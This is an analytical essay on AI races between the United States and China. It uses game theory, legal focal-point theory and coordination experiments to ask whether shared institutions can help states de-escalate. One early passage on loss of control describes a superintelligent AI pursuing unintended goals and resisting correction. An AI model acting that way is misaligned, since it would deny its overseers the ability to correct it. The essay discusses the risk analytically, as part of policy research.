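# International institutions as focal points for de-escalating AI technology races

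## AI races between states and the terms used to analyse them

An AI race between states is a competition in which each state develops artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as it can because it expects its rivals to do the same. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China, whose companies lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Both governments might prefer a slower, safer pace but fail to reach it because neither wants to slow down alone. One proposed solution is a shared body, an international institution that the competing states belong to or whose findings they accept.

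### Who competes, and for what

Companies develop most of the technology, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei on the Chinese side. Governments speed them up or slow them down with industrial policy, export controls and limits on investment. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. They then simplify this to a model in which each country is a single player that can always go faster by moving resources away from risk mitigation. This simplification is common, but it hides the difficulty that a president who agrees to slow down must still get several competing companies to do so.

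The goal of the race, in most accounts, is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. A further stage is superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Abraham and colleagues think the first to reach AGI could plausibly gain influence over standards, access to new markets, and strategic and military advantage. In Washington, the military side has become prominent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions a roadmap to superintelligence in China, which Alibaba's chief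 executive announced in 2025 with more than $53 billion of investment.

### Why a race might be dangerous

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers, the most familiar of which is losing the race. At most one state can win, and it need not be the United States. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage over every other military, the losers will have to accept the winner's terms.

An AI race could lead to war before either side wins it. Planners cannot count AI the way they count missiles and aircraft, and tests of its capabilities are often wrong, so two governments may each believe that they would win a war. A state that thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent lead has a reason to strike early, or to move against Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about part of this argument, because leaders may dismiss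 superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they add that Washington did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

Loss of control is the one danger of an AI race that has no precedent in older arms races. A system far more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never meant to give it and resist correction. Careful development takes longer, so a race draws time and money away from safety work, and the least cautious competitor may determine the outcome for everyone. Nobody knows how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but this reflects how worried researchers are, not how large the risk is.

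Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn these dangers into an argument against racing on the racers' own terms. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Grant both assumptions, and three barriers stand between the racer and the prize:

- **War.** A rival that understands the stakes will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack it. The racer escapes only if the rival is unaware (in which case there was no race to win), if the project stays secret (hard, with data centres of that size), or if the rival expects to win (in which case the race is close and leaves no margin for safety).
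- **Loss of control.** An advantage over every military and every other AI system implies a very sudden jump in capability, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people who command such a system would have the same advantage over their own fellow citizens, and liberal democracy might not survive it.

The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but much weaker against a government that only wants to keep a general technological advantage over China. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this aim from a race to superintelligence and describe it as still the dominant view in US politics when they wrote. They also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build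 superintelligence if it holds back. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead. The decision depends on what it expects China to do, because it would hold back if it put the second chance below 10 per cent and its other views stayed the same.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether speed makes a race more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that states miscalculate most when they cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a fast, visible run to AGI could be safer than a long one that is hard to observe. Her case depends on governments being able to observe one another's progress, which a race gives them reasons to hide. Miles Brundage replies in effect that corner-cutting has already begun, and points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each reserve the right to relax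 their safeguards if competitors do. James Fearon thinks AGI would neither enable a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence. If he is right, the winner would gain less than both the racers and their critics suppose.

### The dispute over the word "race"

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if there were one. Much of the later debate is about whether there is a race or only talk of one.

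A race normally has a finishing line, but Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observes that the Biden administration thought of AI as a contest one could lead without ever winning, and that Xi Jinping similarly speaks of taking the lead and winning advantages. The Trump administration thinks the race has an end and intends to reach it first. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, object to the term on economic grounds. Racers compete for something that only one of them can enjoy, whereas an openly released model can run in both countries at once. This objection applies better to the use of models than to military position, since two states cannot both be the stronger.

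Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that the United States itself has loosened controls on chip exports to China, which is odd for a state in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to American technology companies, which promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy.

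The sceptics have the stronger case on the evidence, because there is little public proof of a Chinese sprint, though secret programmes would leave little. But a self-fulfilling belief is still a problem. If each government speeds up because it believes the other is speeding up, they are in a race in the sense that matters for game theory, even if that belief was unjustified at first.

### Four payoffs and two games

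Game theory reduces the situation to a choice that each state makes without knowing the other's: race, or show restraint. Four numbers then describe how well a state does. T is its payoff from racing alone, C from mutual restraint, R from mutual racing, and S from restraint while the rival races. (Many papers use R for the *reward* of cooperating and P for the *punishment* when both defect, so the letters need checking.)

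Two states compete for a prize worth 4. They split it equally if both race or if neither does, and a sole racer takes all of it. Each state that races also creates a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 1. If neither races, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 − 1 = 3 and its rival gets −1. If both race, each gets 2 − 2 = 0.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | C = 2 | S = −1 |
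| **State races** | T = 3 | R = 0 |

A state gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does: 3 rather than 2 if the rival holds back, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which underlies the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out this argument and disputes it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game scenarios for assessing AI safety risks, includes a version about autonomous weapons. In it, the outcome is good for both sides if they both keep to a verifiable limit. A side does best if it accelerates while the other keeps to the limit, and by far the worst if it keeps to the limit while the other quietly accelerates.

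Now change the numbers so that mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| **State races** | T = 2 | R = 1 |

A state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), and to race if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The term "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own.

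An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no state can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart, so meeting at either shop is stable. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual racing. The assurance game has two, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

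With the payoffs in the second table, restraint has the higher expected payoff for a state if the chance that its rival also restrains is greater than one half. Katzke and Futerman's matrix, read in the way that their text requires, gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. They conclude that verification (the means by which states check that others keep an agreement) need not be perfect. This is correct for their numbers, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the game and did not estimate them.

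Abraham and colleagues find that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration. When the risks outweigh the benefit, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the race between states as an assurance game, in which a state's payoff is 5 if nobody races and 3 if it races alone.

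In the prize example, if each racer lowers every state's payoff by more than 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is not an assurance game. It becomes an assurance game if the first racer lowers every state's payoff by 3, because one uncontrolled system is enough for a disaster, and a second racer lowers it by only 1 more. Racing alone then yields 1, less than the 2 from mutual restraint, and restraint while the rival races yields −3, worse than the −2 from mutual racing. The main point of disagreement is whether a state that raced alone and won would prefer that outcome to mutual restraint.

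### Playing more than once

States choose repeatedly whether to race. In a repeated game, the same players face the same kind of choice each round and can respond to what happened before, so if one state races today, its rival may respond by racing tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the weight on the future (economists call it the discount factor), a number between 0 and 1 for how much a state values the next round relative to this one. At a weight of 0.9, a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1.8 now. At 0.1, it is worth 0.2, so threats about the next round have little effect.

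Repeating a game can also change what kind of game it is. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. A single round therefore poses no dilemma, because both players prefer the unsafe pace. But unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety is worth more, even though each player still has an incentive to develop unsafely in every round.

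### What de-escalation means

De-escalation is a reciprocated and reversible reduction in the speed or danger of AI development. States can make such reductions in successive rounds and resume them after a lapse.

De-escalation differs from disarmament, in which a state gives up capabilities it already has. A state that de-escalates can keep its models, chips and researchers and build the next generation more slowly than it could. This is pacing, and a pause is the limiting case. A permanent ban is different because it does not proceed in rounds and cannot be reversed. Even the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for in October 2025 is not permanent, since it would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues, who analyse a moratorium of this sort, give each state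 two options, to race or to stop completely. De-escalation also includes slowing down without stopping. Its reversibility makes a first step less risky, because a state that finds it is the only one holding back can speed up again before the damage grows.

Dialogue is not de-escalation either. Werbach lists many examples of dialogue, including the understanding between Biden and Xi in late 2024 that only a human may launch a nuclear strike, and meetings of Chinese and Western scientists on extreme AI risks. Such talks can change what governments expect of each other, but they do not slow any training runs.

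### Why propose a shared body

In an assurance game, neither state can work out from the payoffs alone which equilibrium the other expects. They need a focal point, an outcome that each expects the other to expect. A rival's promise is a poor focal point because the rival would make the same promise if it meant to cheat. A finding from an institution that both accept reaches both at once, and each knows that the other has it. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until states have coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks, and Babic and Wong call for multilateral institutions that can settle disputes. Rendall and colleagues warn that proposals for an international agency face some of the same problems as the plans for international control of atomic energy. The contributors to Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control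 is poorly suited to AGI. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. An AI body would need more access than nuclear inspectors have, or would have to accept less certainty.

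## What a focal point is and how an institution becomes one

The hope that a shared institution could steer two states towards restraint goes back to an idea of the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City but had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time. People expected others to think of Grand Central, even though it is not an especially good place to meet. It helped that the respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at that station. A focal point can be quite arbitrary, as long as both people notice it and each knows that the other will.

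In the assurance game, a state does better by holding back than by racing if it believes the probability *p* that its rival will hold back is above one half. At *p* = 0.4, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the state races. At *p* = 0.7, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7, so it holds back. The prize and the dangers are the same in both cases, so the state's choice changes only because it expects something different from its rival.

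Privately reassuring one government is not enough. Suppose Washington thinks that Beijing would like mutual restraint, and puts the probability that Beijing will hold back, *p*, at 0.7. If Washington also believes that Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at only 0.4, it should expect Beijing to race, so its estimate of 0.7 is too high. Washington may also have doubts about what Beijing thinks Washington believes. A public statement that both governments hear removes these doubts together. Public statements can also do harm, because leaders who keep announcing a race make everyone expect one.

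### Terms, verdicts and venues

An institution can give states a shared expectation about the terms of restraint, the verdict on a particular act, or the venue for handling a crisis.

An institution's terms define what counts as restraint. Two governments may both want to slow down, but one may take this to mean smaller training runs and the other fewer military uses. Each will then see the other continue doing what it thought both had given up. A published limit, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, gives both governments the same standard for judging each other's restraint.

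A verdict settles whether somebody crossed that line. A company might train a model just below the ceiling and then improve it with a second round of training. If the two governments disagree about whether the second round counts towards the total, one will think it is responding to a breach, and the other will think its rival has broken the agreement without cause.

The venue matters most when something has gone wrong and governments have little time to decide whom to call. McDowell (2018), in *Law, Settlement Failure, and the Timing of Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes*, studied when states propose taking a territorial dispute to a court or an arbitrator. States were more likely to propose this after attempts at a settlement had failed. Clear legal arguments did not make proposals more likely on their own, but they strengthened the effect of failed settlements, and their clarity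 mattered more than which state had the better case. McDowell's explanation is that clear law gives states a default when talks break down. This work is a conference poster, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that states need to know the venue before a crisis.

### Enforcement, legitimacy and information

Institutions influence states in other ways too, and it is easy to credit a focal point with work that something else did.

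Enforcement changes the payoffs, while a focal point leaves all four as they were. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state got 3 from racing alone and 2 from mutual restraint. An institution that could penalize a state by more than 1 for racing alone would reduce the 3 to below 2 and turn the dilemma into an assurance game.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has no police of its own. In *The World Courts Enforcement Dilemma*, Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) propose that other states enforce some of its judgments. Only the parties to a case have to comply with the court's decision, but the paper argues that they owe this compliance to the wider international community as well, because the court offers states a peaceful alternative to force. If other states acted on this, defying the court would have worse consequences. The focal-point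 theory addresses why states so often comply without being forced to.

A legitimate institution is one that states think they ought to obey. An institution can be a focal point even if states don't think this. If the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a passer-by starts directing traffic, most drivers will follow the passer-by's directions, even though the passer-by has no right to give them. They do so because each driver expects the others to follow the directions, and anyone who doesn't may cause a collision.

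Information changes what a state believes about the world, for instance when inspectors find an undeclared data centre. A focal point can help even when the facts are already known. Two governments may know exactly how large a training run was and still need somebody to settle whether it was a breach. Many verdicts both provide information and serve as focal points, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which effect mattered.

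### How a ruling without force can change behaviour

In 1872, an arbitration tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage that the *Alabama*, a British-built ship in Confederate service, had caused during the American Civil War. The tribunal had no means of making Britain pay, and Britain paid. The legal scholars Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in anarchy*, ask why. Their answer applies to international courts a theory that McAdams had already put forward in *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), and it has four premises:

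1. Coordination problems are common even between enemies. Two states that claim the same piece of poor land each want the other to give way, but both would rather lose the land than fight a war over it. Game theorists call this Hawk/Dove. It has two equilibria, and in each of them one state insists on its claim (plays Hawk) while the other gives way (plays Dove).
2. States that meet such problems again and again develop conventions, which pick out one of the equilibria. For example, they may come to expect that the first possessor of a territory will insist and that others will give way.
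3. Every convention has gaps. States can disagree about the rule (does planting a flag count as possession?) or about the facts (who planted one first?). Both may then play Hawk, each expecting the other to give way.
4. A third party can close the gap by announcing an answer. Once the loser expects the winner to insist, it does better to give way than to fight.

A ruling can therefore change what states do even if the court cannot punish them and neither side regards it as legitimate. The ruling works as a focal point when the rule is unclear. When the facts are unclear, Ginsburg and McAdams think it works as a signal, because the parties treat it as evidence and revise their beliefs. Signaling requires more of the court, because a tribunal known to favor one side would give the other no reason to change its mind. This is why *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* gives judicial impartiality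 a role in its theory.

One of their cases is Palmas, an island south of the Philippines that now belongs to Indonesia. The United States claimed it as Spain's successor, on the ground that Spanish sailors had discovered it, and the Netherlands claimed it because the Dutch had long exercised authority there. In 1928 an arbitrator decided that continuous authority counted for more than discovery, and the Americans gave up their claim.

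Palmas is an easy case for the theory, since neither state would have gone to war over it. Ginsburg and McAdams treat the use of force as the limit of what the ICJ can coordinate. The court's emergency orders, which apply while a case is pending, have had much less success than the *Alabama* award. The court held in its 2001 *LaGrand* judgment that these orders are binding. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* reports that states have since complied with about half of them, and that the share is falling. Many of these disputes are ongoing and highly political. States also often choose which disputes to take to court, so a good record of compliance partly reflects how little they had at stake.

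An AI race partly resembles both kinds of case. The two sides may prefer almost any settlement to a fight, as the parties did over Palmas, but the stakes are high and the disputed conduct is still going on. The second premise is the hardest to satisfy. States have had centuries to form customs about land but hardly any time to form them about how fast to train AI models, so a new body would have to establish the terms before it could interpret them.

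Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, reaches a similar conclusion about the Security Council, which is not a court. Since at least the Gulf War of 1990–91, states have acted as if using force without the Council's approval would hurt them. Law and morality explain this poorly, because the Council is a political body whose members bargain over their votes. Voeten argues that governments and citizens look to the Council for reassurance about the consequences of an intervention. Other states want to limit American power while still cooperating with the United States, and none of them can resist effectively alone. They therefore need a common view of which actions go too far. The Council's decisions provide one, so a government that acts without approval can expect many others to resist at the same time.

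On this account, the focal point influences bystanders, who then supply some of the enforcement the institution lacks. Something similar could happen with AI if countries that make chip-manufacturing equipment or host data centres based their response on the same finding. But the prospect of resistance does not always deter states, as the United States showed when it invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authorisation from the UN Security Council. The Council could also hardly rule against the United States or China, since each can veto its resolutions.

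### Evidence from territorial disputes

Cases like the *Alabama* and Palmas show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates. Huth, Croco and Appel (2011), in *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, tested for it in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000. They examined three choices: whether a state that wanted to change the status quo negotiated or used force, whether the two sides reached a final settlement, and whether they preferred a court or arbitration to bilateral talks. They hypothesised that law becomes a focal point when the relevant principles are unambiguous and clearly favour one side. In many disputes, several settlements would leave both states better off but leaders disagree over who receives what, and clear law singles out one of those settlements. They report strong and consistent support for their hypotheses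 across the period.

A legal focal point favours one side in a dispute. *Bringing Law to the Table* (2013), by Huth and colleagues, analyses the settlements that states negotiated in the same years. They argue that the state with the better legal claim pushes for favourable terms and gets them. In *International law, territorial disputes, and foreign direct investment*, Carter, Wellhausen and Huth (2019) extend the reasoning to companies. They expect companies to invest more in a country if its dispute has a legal focal point, because the dispute then looks likely to end peacefully.

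These studies are observational, and the law may be clearest where the dispute was mild to begin with. There is also a rival explanation for why leaders go to court. *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006) tested three explanations, including "political cover", the idea that a leader can make an unpopular concession more safely if a court has ordered it. It found considerable support for this idea. Political cover would be useful for AI too, because a president who has to tell several competing companies to slow down might be glad to point to an international finding, even if the finding didn't change what the other government expected.

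Clear law also has a drawback. Huth, Croco and Appel (2012) report in *Law and the Use of Force in World Politics* that a state with a legal advantage is less likely to use force first but more likely to escalate once fighting has begun. A government with a favourable verdict on an AI breach might likewise respond more harshly if its rival ignored the verdict.

The findings depend on the law clearly favouring one side, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. No state has a legal right to be ahead in AI in the way it may have legal title to a valley. An institution that proposed terms of restraint would have to make them seem obvious to both sides without existing law to draw on.

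### When one side gains more than the other

A focal point can help states settle on one of several equilibria, but it cannot create one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better to race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so an announcement that both will hold back, even from a body everyone trusts, gives neither a reason to do so. The announcement can help only if repeated play or a change in the payoffs has already made mutual restraint an equilibrium.

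Two sides may find it hard to choose between several equilibria when each prefers a different one. Schelling asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without communicating. One player would get a larger reward if both said heads, and the other would if both said tails. Most players in both roles said heads. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* recounts his conjecture that people will accept the smaller share if their need to coordinate is strong enough.

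Later experiments have cast doubt on this conjecture. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine that they and a stranger would each win $100 if both went to the same Chicago skyscraper, either the famous Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street. Of 60 people, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower. When the two players' rewards differed, only about 60 per cent of 99 people chose it. Two people who each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the tower will choose the same building about 52 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if they had tossed coins.

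Crawford and colleagues had pairs of players choose between the letters X and Y, and paid each player $5 if their choices matched. Seventy-six per cent chose X, enough for two random players to match 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then paid one player $5 and the other $6 for a match on X, and reversed the amounts for a match on Y. X was chosen by 33 per cent of the players who would get the smaller sum from it and 61 per cent of those who would get the larger sum. The matching rate fell to 46 per cent. Even a ten-cent difference in payment lowered the rate below the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

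*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) reports an experiment on whether people take more care when more is at stake. Each of 288 students at the University of East Anglia chose once between A and B. In the unequal games, a match paid one player 20 per cent more than the other.

| Lower reward for a match | Matching rate, equal rewards | Matching rate, unequal rewards |
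|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 74.6% | 49.7% |
| £5 | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| £15 | 95.8% | 49.7% |

Higher stakes helped a great deal when the players had nothing to disagree about, and not at all when they did.

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, give some idea why. They put 142 students into teams of two, and each student wrote a message to persuade their partner how to play against another team. When rewards were equal, students often began with the option that stood out and asked what everyone ought to do. When rewards were unequal, most began by assuming that players would go for their own larger reward, and then tried to outguess them. A few gave way, including one who wrote, "Ok, for 4ct one can also give in." But giving way only helps if the other side doesn't also give way.

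Now suppose that the United States leads in AI, China lags, and both prefer any common limit to a race. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead, while a higher ceiling would let China catch up before both stopped. The payoffs might look like this, with the American one first:

| | China works to a freeze | China works to a higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **United States works to a freeze** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
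| **United States works to a higher ceiling** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both limits are equilibria, and either side would lose only 1 by accepting the limit it likes less. If each holds out for its preferred limit, they lose two or three times as much. The numbers are invented, but the structure is the same as in the X and Y game. A leader and a laggard will rarely find terms that suit them equally well.

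Much of this may not carry over to governments. The students played anonymously, could not talk to the other side, and had only a letter of the alphabet to guide them. Governments negotiate for months and can compensate the side that gets the worse deal. In the territorial disputes, law seems to have helped leaders settle on terms that clearly favoured one of them, plausibly because a legal principle, unlike the letter X, gives the loser grounds for accepting less. If so, a shared body is unlikely to achieve much by simply naming a number. Its terms would need to follow from a principle that both governments already accept, or leave the two roughly equal.

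Equal terms may not be obvious to everyone either. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) had more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States, play a game with two very unequal equilibria and a third that split a slightly smaller total equally. How people played depended on their culture. China was not one of the two main countries, but the result is a reason not to assume that a compromise that seems natural in Washington will also seem natural in Beijing.

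### When institutions compete

If two meeting places are equally famous, two people who choose between them independently will miss each other half the time. Two institutions that set rules on the same issue can cause the same problem. Suppose one body sets a ceiling on training runs, and another, with different members, sets a higher one. A state whose training runs fall between the two will break the lower ceiling and cite the higher one. Its rival must then guess which ceiling the state means to observe, which is the uncertainty a shared body was supposed to remove.

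The law of the sea offers some evidence. After the Second World War, international conferences and courts proposed different rules for drawing maritime boundaries. In *The law behind dispute onset*, Yüksel (2024) finds that disputes were more likely to begin when the law was more uncertain, and argues that the uncertainty gave states the opportunity and the incentive to claim too much. The ICJ's 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf shows how a court can contribute to this uncertainty. Ginsburg and McAdams count the judgment as a success because it helped Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands divide the seabed and develop its gas. But the court held that Germany did not have to follow the rule in a 1958 convention, which left other countries with two approaches to choose from. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* notes this sort of trade-off between resolving one dispute and avoiding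 later ones.

Several institutions can coexist without splitting expectations if each does a different job. States could rely on a treaty for terms, a panel of scientists for verdicts on training runs, and a direct line between leaders for talks in a crisis. Expectations start to split when two bodies give different verdicts on the same training run.

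## When mutual restraint can be an equilibrium

The assurance game assumes payoffs that make mutual restraint an equilibrium. Several models from 2026 derive how dangerous AI and how valuable a lead must be for such payoffs to arise.

The most detailed model comes from two economists at MIT and Columbia University. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take up a call that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in September 2026 for AI companies to "pace the frontier". They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

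### A race with a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm can choose any speed of AI development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past progress, so a pause leaves capability unchanged. The more capable firm sets the frontier.

A safety threshold, X, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which lies between 0 and 1. It stands for the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle at the time. As long as the frontier stays at or below the threshold, nothing goes wrong. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. If D is the distance of the frontier above the threshold, the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) is:

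- λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0
- λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0

Here λ₀ is the jump in hazard at the moment of crossing, which may be zero, and φ(D) is the part of the hazard that grows with distance. The chance of reaching a given date without disaster is *e* raised to minus the total hazard up to then. A hazard of 0.1 that lasts for one unit of time leaves about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

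The hazard depends on distance, not speed. A firm that pauses after crossing the threshold is therefore still in danger until the threshold catches up, and a laggard adds no danger while it is catching up, however fast it moves.

Until disaster strikes, firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). The number α measures how much its own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally. The firm's expected payoff adds up these profits over time:

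V₁ = ∫ e^(−rt) × (chance of no disaster by time t) × e^(αA₁ − βA₂) dt

The discount rate, *r*, shrinks profits that lie further ahead. A high *r* means a low weight on the future.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are tied race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still expose them to danger. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

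### Three levels of risk

The hazard changes as a race goes on, so the model summarizes it as one number, the effective hazard *h*. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the changing hazard does. The result depends on how *h* compares with two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, and if both pace, their profits grow at *g* times that rate. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) and removes a risk of *h*. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. It is larger because the rival does not slow down in return.

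One of the paper's examples sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The payoffs below are for two firms that start level at the threshold, in multiples of a firm's initial profit rate.

| Effective hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
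| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

At the lowest hazard, a mutual slowdown isn't worthwhile even if it is guaranteed. At the highest hazard, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle region, each firm would rather pace than race but cannot achieve this by slowing down alone. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. It slows to the threshold speed and lets its rival catch up. If the rival slows down too, the leader's payoff is 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again without its lead and gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had never slowed down. With these payoffs, the leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to follow.

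The paper does not discuss focal points, but one would make the most difference in this middle region. Below the region, an announcement would be as useless as in the prisoner's dilemma, and above it, a leader has a reason to slow down regardless of what it expects. Within the region, an institution that raised the leader's estimate from 10 to 30 per cent would change the leader's choice.

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the harm that each side suffers from the other's progress. This matters when applying the model to states, because a government may fear a rival's AI much more than a company fears losing sales. Raising β from 1 to 1.8 in the example moves the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the upper one at 1. Each side now gains more when the other slows down, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium at much lower risk, but mutual racing remains as stable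 as before. On this reading, intense rivalry between states makes expectations more important but does not rule out restraint.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. It makes racing safer too, but firms that keep to a fast-rising threshold grow almost as quickly as firms that race. At g = 0.9 the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance, because the worst risks then come late in a race.

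Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not pace. If the frontier is already far above the threshold when they consider pacing, continuing to race is worth more to them than a long and dangerous wait. If an institution proposes pacing late, the same two competitors may no longer want it, even though their preferences have not changed.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to mutual racing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either has stopped. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, but a single misread signal would end restraint permanently.

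Some of the model's assumptions favor racing. A disaster costs the firms only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society, as a government presumably would. The effect of assuming that the safety threshold moves at a fixed speed is harder to assess. In practice, a race might draw researchers and money away from safety work, which would strengthen the case for pacing. But a long pause might deprive safety researchers of new systems to study.

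### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. But AI companies use their AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival cannot see the new capability, and the capability earns no profit and creates no risk.

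A firm that secretly moves from speed *g* to full speed builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone notices. Its rival can respond by racing but cannot undo the lead, and the first firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

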